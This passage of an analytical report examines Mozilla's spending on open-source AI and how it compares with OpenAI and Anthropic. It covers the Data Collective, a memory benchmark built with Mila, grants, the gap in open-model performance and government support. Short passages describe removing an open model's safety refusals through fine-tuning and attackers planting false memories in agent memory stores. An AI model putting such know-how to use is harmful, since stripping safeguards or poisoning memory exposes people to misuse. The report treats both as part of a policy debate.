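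Mozilla has much more power over the Collective than over the start-ups it invests in. The Collective is a subsidiary of Mozilla.org, and Mozilla lists its directors as Lewis-Jong, Amy Keating and Nabiha Syed, who runs the Foundation. The Foundation has committed up to $10 million, of which it had provided $5 million by May 2026. It may release the rest in stages, since Lewis-Jong says the company will not "get to exist" if it misses its mission targets.

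In September 2026, the Mozilla Data Collective (2026) announced that it had raised $5 million. By then, its datasets covered more than 450 languages, and it had passed a target for annualised revenue. Three days later, Pollard still described the company as a Mozilla.org subsidiary, so Mozilla does not seem to have lost control of it through the fundraising.

The 5% platform fee will probably take a long time to cover the Collective's costs, since buyers would have to spend $100 million on licences to produce $5 million in fees. Paid datasets had also been available for only seven weeks when the Collective announced it had passed its revenue target. Much of the revenue therefore probably came from other work, such as finding or producing data to order.

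Large companies have started to take more interest in these languages. The Gates Foundation's new coalition has 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, and aims to reach more than 3 billion people in five years. Google is funding a project to collect over 150,000 hours of speech in India, about five times what Common Voice has worldwide. Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic admitted to Pollard that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular".

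This weakens Mozilla's argument that the market will leave such languages out, although a charity had to bring the companies together. It could also benefit the Collective, because companies that want to catch up will need data that isn't on the web. Mozilla would then be helping OpenAI and Anthropic improve their products, but on terms the data's owners had agreed to.

### Memory that moves with the user

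Someone who has used ChatGPT for a year has given it information about their preferences, their work and the people they write to. If they switch to another chatbot, the new one won't have that information. A library like any-llm changes where requests go but doesn't transfer the user's history.

Mozilla chose this problem for its first project with Mila, a Montreal AI research institute with more than 1,500 affiliated researchers. Mila (2026) announced the partnership on 26 March and called it Mozilla's first with a major AI research lab. Mozilla contributed an initial C$1 million (roughly US$700,000) and engineering help, according to BetaKit's *Mila teams up with Mozilla to build open-source AI tools*.

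One way to make memory portable is to keep it outside the model, in a store that the user controls and any approved agent can query. Suppose someone has kidney disease. An agent that orders their medicines may need the diagnosis, while one that books restaurants needs only their preference for low-salt food. If they later replace a Claude agent with a Mistral one, the new agent can query the same store.

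The store would then have to decide what each agent may see. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, give three reasons for leaving this decision to the memory system:

- The information outlasts any single agent, so something has to keep honouring a request to delete it.
- One person may use many agents, and the least careful of them could expose everything.
- An agent that is trying to finish a task will use whatever helps, whether or not the user would want it to.

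HEAMS, which came out in November 2026, is a set of ten tests for memory systems. Five measure how well a system helps an agent, one measures resistance to attack, and four measure privacy and user control. The researchers, nine from Mila and one from Mozilla, also released a prototype memory system called MilaMem and software that can give any memory system rules for storing and sharing information.

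In their experiments, systems that performed well could still do badly on privacy, security or user control. Rules about what a system may share reduced inappropriate disclosures but also made the agent less helpful. For example, the person with kidney disease might get a worse meal plan from an agent that couldn't see the diagnosis. Rules about what to store and share also made it harder for an attacker to influence an agent by planting false memories.

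In December, Mozilla released the Agent Memory System Card, a template for describing memory systems. Mozilla hopes people will compare these systems "the same way you compare cars" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *Memory should be sovereign, and measurable*).

These releases are useful, but they don't yet give ordinary users what Mozilla and Mila described in March. Goel and colleagues treat portability as a design feature for developers to describe in the card, and none of the ten tests measures it. The tests also cover only one person's memory in chat conversations and don't check whether a system asks for permission when the user has told it to. Even a finished tool would face a commercial obstacle, because OpenAI has little reason to make it easy for people to take ChatGPT's memory elsewhere.

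On 17 September, the partners announced a second initiative, on trustworthy open-source technology, according to Mila's *News and Announcements*. Surman told Hemmadi that he wants open-source AI to be as easy to use as ChatGPT or Claude "in the next year or two". At current funding levels, the work with Mila can be only a small part of that effort.

### Grants, fellowships and incubators

The Foundation also pays people outside Mozilla. One of its main programmes was the Data Futures Lab, an incubator for better ways to manage data. The Siegel Family Endowment (2024), which helped fund the lab, wrote that it did not expect every project to become independent. The lab aimed to shift power over how companies use data and hoped some of its ideas would spread.

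Mozilla Foundation's *The Data Futures Lab welcomes its 2024 Infrastructure Fund awardees* describes two typical projects. Fundación Vía Libre in Argentina was building a dataset of local stereotypes that organisations could use to check language models for discrimination. The Data Science Law Lab at the University of Pretoria was designing a fairer licence for data. Projects like these are unlikely to interest a venture fund, but other groups can reuse the results.

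Mozilla's published amounts for this work look inconsistent at first:

| Spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Grants and fellowships in the audited accounts | $6.4 million | 2023 |
| Grants and fellowships in the audited accounts | $2.2 million | 2024 |
| "Grants awarded", on the Foundation's home page | $35 million | Not stated |
| Philanthropic programmes | $125 million | Since 2020 |
| Data Collective | Up to $10 million | $5 million by May 2026 |
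| First project with Mila | C$1 million | From March 2026 |

The $125 million is probably so much larger because it includes the cost of running programmes as well as grants. If the Mozilla Foundation has awarded all $35 million of its grants since 2020, they would make up 28% of the $125 million.

Timing also makes the audited figures uneven. Under American accounting rules, a charity generally records a grant when it makes a firm promise, even if it pays the money over several years. A year with few new promises can therefore show low grant spending even though recipients are still being paid from earlier ones.

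Even so, a fall of two thirds in one year is large. In November of that year, 2024, the Foundation laid off about 30% of its staff in a restructuring. The layoffs came too late to explain most of the drop in grants, so both probably resulted from the same change of direction. Surman said in Tech Brew's *Mozilla president discusses the future of open-source AI and advocacy under Trump* that the restructuring "hasn't affected Mozilla's mission at all". The Foundation's aims may not have changed, but it had fewer people to pursue them.

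Mozilla seems to have moved some of the money to projects it runs itself. By May 2026, the Foundation had put $5 million into the Data Collective, more than twice what it recorded for all grants and fellowships in 2024. This fits the strategy, under which the Foundation is meant to build things. But for a small group in Argentina or South Africa, a platform for sharing data does not replace a grant to create it.

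Mozilla gave no amounts for the incubator groups it promised for 2026 or for a residency called Creative Futures. The 2025 accounts, which will probably come out around the turn of the year, should show whether the fall in grants was temporary.

### Why charitable work has to grow with the investments

As a charity, the Foundation pays no income tax on most of its own investment returns. In exchange, US tax authorities expect its programmes to be "commensurate in scope" with its financial resources, a principle from a 1964 ruling on a charity that earned most of its income from renting out an office building. That charity could keep its tax exemption if it gave to other charities in proportion to its means.

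Mozilla's strategy requires charitable programmes to keep pace with investment returns, because if investments grew for years while programmes stayed the same size, the Foundation would start to look like an investment fund with a small charity attached.

The law doesn't require a public charity such as the Mozilla Foundation to spend a fixed percentage of its assets each year. Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, generally have to pay out about 5% of their investment assets annually. On the group's $1,331.2 million in cash and investments, that would be about $67 million, roughly three times what Mozilla has been spending on philanthropic programmes. The comparison is harsh on Mozilla because part of the $1,331.2 million belongs to its taxable companies.

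Grants are also only one way to meet the requirement. Common Voice and public education count as charitable work, and support for the Data Collective probably does too if it serves the Foundation's purpose. The drop to $2.2 million therefore doesn't mean Mozilla's tax status is in danger. But the group's net assets rose by $69.5 million in the same year, and if its investments do as well as Mozilla hopes, the Foundation will have to spend more on charitable work, whether or not Mozilla's companies need the money.

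## Whether the spending can counter OpenAI and Anthropic

Mozilla wants its charitable programmes, companies and investments together to counterbalance the largest AI firms. It could counter OpenAI and Anthropic by matching their models, taking their customers, limiting their power by making it easy for customers to leave, or influencing the rules and standards they work under. Mozilla has almost no chance of matching the models with its own money. Its most promising work is in helping customers leave and influencing rules, which cost far less.

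| Way to counter the labs | Mozilla's closest cases | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Match their models | Flower, Adaption | Flower's Endeavor scores close to the leaders, but it is closed and builds on other companies' open weights |
| Take their customers | Mistral in Firefox, Oumi | A beta in a few countries, and tools for replacing large models in narrow jobs |
| Give customers a way out | any-llm, Otari, portable memory with Mila | Working tools for developers, few known users, no finished memory tool |
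| Influence rules and standards | Data Collective, memory card, policy work | More than 600 datasets on their owners' terms; effect on governments hard to trace |

Trail, Galtea and the other testing companies don't fit well in any row, because they help customers use OpenAI's models as readily as anyone else's.

### The money on each side

Hemmadi, citing the data company PitchBook, reported that OpenAI had raised about $186 billion and Anthropic about $61 billion by April 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculated from the filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to list its shares in October, and still had $131 billion.

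Anthropic's November listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) gives more than $100 billion, possibly because that figure includes shares sold after the initial pricing. Anthropic did not receive all of the money, because existing shareholders also sold shares. OpenAI's total has probably changed less since April, as it was still trying to close a $20 billion round in early December.

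The table compares these sums with Mozilla's reserves, and the labs' spending with the roughly $130 million Mozilla planned to spend on AI in 2026.

| | Mozilla | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending in 2026 | $130 million on AI | About $80 billion | About $52 billion |
| Multiple of Mozilla's AI budget | 1 | About 600 | About 400 |
| Reserves, or money raised | $1.4 billion | $186 billion by April | $141 billion before listing |
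| Multiple of Mozilla's reserves | 1 | About 130 | About 100 |

The 2026 spending figures are estimates. OpenAI's $80 billion is the sum of the $35 billion it expects in revenue and the $45 billion in cash it expects to use up. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of the year, so Anthropic's costs in that period were about $17 billion. Its costs were about $17.4 billion in the third quarter alone, and the table assumes the same for the fourth.

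Both labs are growing so fast that older comparisons understate how much more they spend than Mozilla. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts first reported by Zitron (2026) in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Anthropic's costs that year were about $12.7 billion, based on the revenue and loss given in *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss* (Almazora, 2026).

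The comparison is still a little unfair to Mozilla, because the labs spend much of their money serving paying customers. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development alone in 2025, according to *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. That is about 150 times Mozilla's AI budget. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026)). Annualized, that is about 140 times Mozilla's budget.

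Even by the measures most favorable to Mozilla, each lab spends well over 100 times as much. Mozilla's entire reserves would last about six days at OpenAI's 2026 rate of spending.

### What Firefox and Linux show

Mozilla replies that small organisations have beaten large ones before. Surman told Hemmadi that a "switch to open source" will take place in AI, as it did when Linux spread to servers and Firefox took users from Internet Explorer. Both shifts happened, but large companies provided much of the funding for each.

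AOL, which owned Netscape, gave the new Mozilla Foundation $2 million in 2003. Mozilla released Firefox 1.0 in November 2004, and thousands of supporters helped pay for a two-page advertisement in the New York Times. Google was soon paying Mozilla for searches. In 2005, Mozilla earned about $53 million, most of it from search companies. Volunteers wrote code and persuaded their friends to switch, but Google's payments funded most of Firefox's growth.

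Microsoft also made it easy for Firefox to compete. After releasing Internet Explorer 6 in 2001, it didn't release another major version for five years, and in that time Firefox offered tabs and better pop-up blocking. OpenAI and Anthropic release stronger models every few months, so a challenger can't count on the same neglect.

Firefox's gains didn't last. Google launched Chrome in 2008, and it now accounts for roughly two thirds of the world's browser use. Most of Chrome's code is open source, and it follows open standards. Mozilla can fairly say openness won, but one company again dominates the market, and it provides most of Mozilla's income. An open AI ecosystem could end up the same way, with one or two firms controlling the products people use, even if those products are built from free components.

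Linux is the better precedent for lasting success. Linus Torvalds, a Finnish student, released the first version in 1991, and volunteers did much of the early work. Then companies that sold computers and services saw that a free operating system would make them less dependent on Microsoft and Sun. IBM announced in 2000 that it would spend $1 billion on Linux the next year. That is about $1.8 billion in today's money, more than Mozilla's reserves. By 2017, unpaid developers made only about 8% of the changes to the core of Linux, according to the Linux Foundation. Intel, Red Hat and IBM were among the largest contributors.

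Linux also never dominated every market. It runs on nearly all supercomputers and most servers but few desktop computers. Android phones use the Linux kernel too, but Google decides most of what their users see.

The two histories support a narrower claim than Mozilla's, that small organisations can check a dominant company if other large companies have their own reasons to help. AI has such companies, including Amazon. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic but also releases an open-weight model called Ergo, and its cloud business can earn money from customers of either. But these companies help only while it suits them, and Mozilla has little influence over how long that is.

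The work also has to divide into small pieces. A programmer can fix one bug in Linux on a free evening, and everyone can use the fix at no extra cost. Tools such as any-llm and Flyte can be improved in the same way. Training a leading model doesn't divide up like this, because it takes a huge number of chips working together for months, and the projects that train over the internet are still far behind in computing power. Mozilla is looking for a "Linux-like breakthrough", a comparison that is reasonable for the software around the models but much weaker for the models themselves.

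### How far open models are behind

A movement that can't train leading models could still succeed if others keep releasing good ones. So far, this has been the strongest part of Mozilla's case.

The usual way to measure the gap is to take an open-weight model's score and find out when a closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Other measurements give somewhat larger gaps than Kimi's:

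| Measurement | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 177 days |
| Cyber abilities | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's general index | September 2026 | About 4 months |
| Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Average of 18 benchmarks | June 2026 | Just under 5 months |

The task-length figure is from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which uses data from METR, a nonprofit that tests how long a task (in human working time) a model can finish half the time. For closed models this length has doubled about every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long:

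$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

In the same data, open models have been doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but extrapolations like this have a poor record. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a trend in one popular index and projected that the gap would vanish on that date. Dborin doubted the projection because the average gap over 18 benchmarks had been almost flat for the whole period. On that date, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

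The gap has also widened at times. In the July edition of its report, Mozilla used scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. The lead of closed models fell from 8% in January 2024 to 0.5% that August, but was back up to 3.3% in March 2026, according to IT之家's *Mozilla发布2026开源AI报告* (2026), a summary by a Chinese technology site. These numbers are hard to reconcile with Mozilla's announcement that open models are "no longer playing catch-up", because open models keep catching up and then falling behind again when the next closed model comes out.

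A gap of three to five months matters a lot for some tasks and very little for others. In Mozilla's September edition, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of work in a computer terminal, against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it led a ranking for website code. On expert knowledge work, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead, which corresponds to winning about 63% of direct comparisons. Open models were much worse at finding several facts in a very long document, where DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%.

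All these measurements cover only models that the public can use. OpenAI or Anthropic may be using stronger models internally, so the real gap is probably larger.

### Who trains open models and who uses them

Most of the leading open models come from Chinese companies: Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Tencent. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese companies built seven of those eight. Mozilla's portfolio companies built none of the leading open models. The Chinese models can still be a real alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic for a customer in Europe or Africa, because someone who runs the weights locally doesn't have to send data to China. But a field led by these companies isn't the movement of mission-driven companies and nonprofits that Mozilla describes.

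It isn't quite open source, either. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases in August, and none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* (2025), Surman compared such models to a street hot dog because "you just don't know what's in it". He expected Meta to publish its models' ingredients eventually. Organizations such as the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and a public consortium in Switzerland have released fully open models, but these are not among the leaders.

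According to a study that Surman cites, open models' share of the text processed through OpenRouter grew from 1–2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% by mid-2025. In August 2026, DeepSeek ended Google's 51-week run at the top of OpenRouter by number of requests, the first time an open model had led.

OpenRouter is a poor sample of the whole market, however. People use it to switch between models, while a business that is happy with Claude usually buys it directly from Anthropic or through a cloud provider. OpenRouter is also fairly small. DeepSeek's most popular model processed 18.4 trillion tokens through it in all of June. By August, Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was handling more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). That was twice what OpenAI's developer service handled daily in March. The Fireworks figure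 is better evidence that businesses use open models heavily.

In July, Mozilla estimated that open models accounted for about a third of AI usage but only 4% of revenue. If both figures are right, closed models bring in about 12 times as much money as open ones for the same amount of use. Some of that difference is money customers save, which is what Mozilla wants, but it also leaves the companies that release open models with little revenue from them to fund the next one.

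There is little sign yet that open models are shrinking the labs' business. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, and Mowshowitz considers even that growth disappointing, blaming a temporary dip in the practical quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. OpenAI expects its revenue to triple in 2027. But Cloutier and colleagues think Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich, and they report that investors fear cheap open models will turn AI into a commodity. That would badly hurt the labs' profits, but it was still a forecast at the end of 2026.

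### If companies stop releasing open models

In its strategy, Mozilla named the loss of open models as a threat that could make the whole plan obsolete. Companies release model weights to win developers, push down a competitor's prices, or sell chips and cloud services. Any of them might decide that a strong model is worth more if they keep its weights private.

The record since June 2025 is mixed. In August 2026, Meta went back to releasing open weights, and politicians in Washington debated banning open models but decided against it. That month, DeepSeek also raised its models' output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla calls the first price rise of its kind by an open developer. The increase doesn't stop anyone from downloading the weights, but it suggests that DeepSeek wants to earn more from its models, which would give it more reason to keep the next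 one closed.

Suppose all the leading developers stopped today. The models people had already downloaded would still be good enough for sorting repair requests, but closed models would keep improving. If the length of tasks they can handle went on doubling every 5.5 months, then after a year they could do tasks nearly eight times as long as the best open model could:

$$1.74 \times 2^{12/5.5} \approx 7.9$$

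Otari would still let a business switch between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it would no longer let the business avoid closed models for difficult work.

Mozilla couldn't fill the gap itself. Its AI budget might pay for dozens of training runs like Covenant-72B, but even 80 models of 2023 quality couldn't replace one of 2026 quality. Mozilla could help organise a public effort, as its strategy proposes for public-interest AI, but governments would have to provide nearly all the money. For now, its best protection is that many developers release open models, and that Chinese and American companies have different reasons for doing so. Ending the supply would take several separate decisions, unless the Chinese or American government intervened.

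### Where a small budget could matter

Mozilla can be useful without outspending OpenAI. In his interview with The Innovator, Surman cited a Harvard study of ordinary open-source software. Rebuilding the most widely used packages would cost about $4.2 billion, but if they had never existed and every company had to write its own, companies would spend $8.8 trillion, about 2,000 times as much. Most open-source projects return far less, but the study shows that a modest amount of money can produce a large benefit when everyone can copy the result for free.

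If Mozilla's survey of developers is right, the case for tools is also stronger than the case for more models. In the latest edition, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach production, meaning everyday use by a company's staff or customers. Only 17% of developers said poor performance was a major obstacle.

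Mozilla concludes that "the gap is tooling, not capability". Mozilla makes tools, so this conclusion suits it, and the survey only partly supports it. Developers most often named the cost of computing and infrastructure (27%) as an obstacle, followed by security, privacy and compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and difficult deployment (23%). Good software can help with the last two. Otari can show a business how much it is spending, but it can't make chips cheaper, and some compliance work needs lawyers.

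Mozilla's AI budget could also be justified by a small effect on prices. OpenAI and Anthropic will probably have about $85 billion in combined revenue in 2026. If easier switching led them to charge 0.15% less than they otherwise would, their customers would save about $130 million a year, as much as Mozilla spends on AI. That would still require many of the labs' larger customers to have a credible way to leave, and Otari's known users are mostly developers trying it out. Chinese developers and companies like Fireworks have done far more to push prices down than Mozilla has.

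The labs may be more vulnerable to falling prices than their size suggests. Almazora reports that Anthropic has promised to buy more than $500 billion of computing power and largely cannot cancel, and Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Companies with fixed bills that large need prices to stay high enough to cover them. Anthropic has a large cushion, though, with $131 billion in hand before its listing, and its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026. OpenAI is more exposed, since it expects to use up another $40 billion in 2027.

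Mozilla's money probably makes the most difference in areas where the labs spend little and Chinese developers have no particular interest, such as speech data for languages with few speakers, tests for AI memory, and software that no single supplier controls. In these areas, $5 million can pay for most of a project. These projects would not threaten OpenAI, but they could help people whom OpenAI serves badly.

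### The dispute over safety

Some AI safety researchers think a world full of strong open models would be more dangerous. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block customers, and correct or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this after releasing the weights. Anyone with a copy can remove the model's trained refusals with a small amount of fine-tuning, the same process Oumi wants to make easy for businesses. If researchers later discover that the model can help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, nobody can recall the copies.

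Anthropic estimated in its listing documents that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, according to Nolan. This supports both sides. Because its models are closed, Anthropic could identify these customers and cut them off, which the developer of a downloaded model can't do. But it had already served them and earned roughly $2 billion from them by the end of September.

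In October, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Defenders therefore had about half a year to use the strongest models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers could download something similar. Mozilla's strategy aims for open AI that "matches the capabilities of Big AI", and achieving that would eliminate the defenders' head start.

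Mozilla argues that openness makes AI safer because outsiders can examine it. It writes on its website that closed systems "based on secrecy" have not been better for people's security. Surman has complained that the first international AI safety summit, in Britain in 2023, "wrongly and cynically painted" open source as the bad guy. Mozilla also funded early research at Columbia University that led to ROOST, a nonprofit founded in 2025 to give away safety tools that any company can use.

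Transparency helps with some problems. Outside researchers can study the inner workings of an open-weight model for signs of bias or hidden aims, which they can't do with Claude or ChatGPT. Transparency does little about misuse, because other people's ability to inspect a model won't stop a criminal who has removed its safeguards. Outsiders also can't fully examine a model without proper information about its training data, even if the model is called "open".

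Mozilla also argues that leaving the strongest AI to a few companies is itself dangerous. A government could cut other countries off from a closed model, as many feared when the United States suspended access to Mythos, and a company could use its position for its own ends. At Anthropic, one special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), although a trust with no financial interest chooses most of the board. Someone who worries mostly about concentrated power will reasonably accept more risk of misuse to avoid it, but someone who thinks a single attacker with a strong model could kill millions of people will not.

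Developers could take a position in between by testing models for dangerous abilities before release or waiting until defenders have had time to prepare. They could also leave the riskiest knowledge out of the training data. In Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (2026), Surman presents a framework for openness and treats where the guardrails should sit as an unsettled question. Guardrails in the software around a model, like those that any-guardrail manages, protect only the people who choose to use them.

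The objection applies less to the tools and data Mozilla funds than to the models its plan depends on. A speech dataset or a gateway gives an attacker almost nothing. But the alliance can offer an alternative to the labs only if other companies keep releasing models nearly as strong as the labs' own, and Mozilla has no say in how carefully those companies release them.

### Support from governments

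Governments could supply the money that Mozilla lacks, and several now favour open AI, mostly because they don't want to depend on American companies. Surman lists the commitments in his commentary of June 2026:

- Canada's national AI strategy gives priority to developing open-source AI.
- The European Union has promised to support open alternatives at every level of AI, back start-ups, and write purchasing guidelines that favour open source.
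- The United Kingdom has announced an Open Source Builder's Fund.
- Germany and Japan are looking for ways to include open source in their national strategies.

In its July announcement, Mozilla added India and counted 47 countries that restrict foreign processing of critical data. Such restrictions help open models because a government can run these models on computers in its own country.

Surman has also called on Canadian governments, pension funds and venture investors to put money into open-source AI. In The Innovator, he argued that countries could share about 20% of the underlying infrastructure and then adapt models to their own languages. He pointed to the $109 billion for AI that President Macron had announced in France, and said that if other EU countries did the same, the total could match American investment. Other EU countries may well not do so, and the French money was not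 only for open-source AI.

Public support could do much more than Mozilla's reserves. Purchasing rules are probably the most promising part, because governments buy a lot of software, and requiring them to be able to switch suppliers would create customers for products such as Otari. However, governments often cite "sovereignty" to justify supporting a national champion. Mistral has received money from French government agencies and from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. If each country backs its own company, OpenAI may face more competition, but there may be less of the shared work that Mozilla wants.

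It is also hard to say how much of this Mozilla has caused. It has lobbied for open source for years, and Surman spoke at one of the events around the Paris summit in February 2025, where he thought opinion had shifted. But DeepSeek's release of a strong open model a few weeks earlier, and worries about American reliability, would probably have moved governments toward open-source AI anyway. Mozilla probably has more influence on details, such as how a law defines open-source AI, than on whether governments support it at all.

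### The targets for 2028

Mozilla's own measures of success are of little use for judging whether it can counter OpenAI and Anthropic. Its main financial target is to increase revenue from sources other than search, Google and investment returns by 20% a year, from about $90 million in 2025.

| Year | Non-search revenue needed |
|---|---|
| 2025 | About $90 million |
| 2026 | $108 million |
| 2027 | $130 million |
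| 2028 | $156 million |

Mozilla's strategy also calls for at least three of its organisations to each earn more than $25 million a year from outside sources by 2028, excluding royalties. One already did when Mozilla wrote the strategy in 2025, most likely Mozilla Corporation.

Growth of 20% a year is ambitious but not absurd for an organisation with Mozilla's record of closing new products. Advertising, subscriptions and donations to Thunderbird could provide much of that growth without any success in AI. The target of three organisations looks harder to meet. MZLA, which makes Thunderbird, is a plausible second. Mozilla.ai probably still earns little, and data buyers would have to spend $500 million a year for the Data Collective to earn $25 million from its 5% fee.

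Mozilla hasn't published results against these targets for 2026. That year's accounts will be the first real test, but they may not come out until about a year before the strategy ends.

Reaching $156 million would make Mozilla safer. That would cover about a quarter of its planned 2026 budget, and the additional $66 million a year would replace roughly an eighth of what Google pays. But it is less than Anthropic took in on an average day in the third quarter of 2026.

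The mission target is also a poor measure of the labs' power. Mozilla wants every operating organisation to have at least one flagship AI product that advances the Manifesto, up from 40% in 2025. It could meet this target and both revenue targets without any customer leaving OpenAI. Mozilla could measure its effect more directly by counting how many applications have moved from closed to open models through Otari, or how much their owners saved. Otari already records which model handles each request and what it costs, so Mozilla could publish totals every year with its customers' permission.
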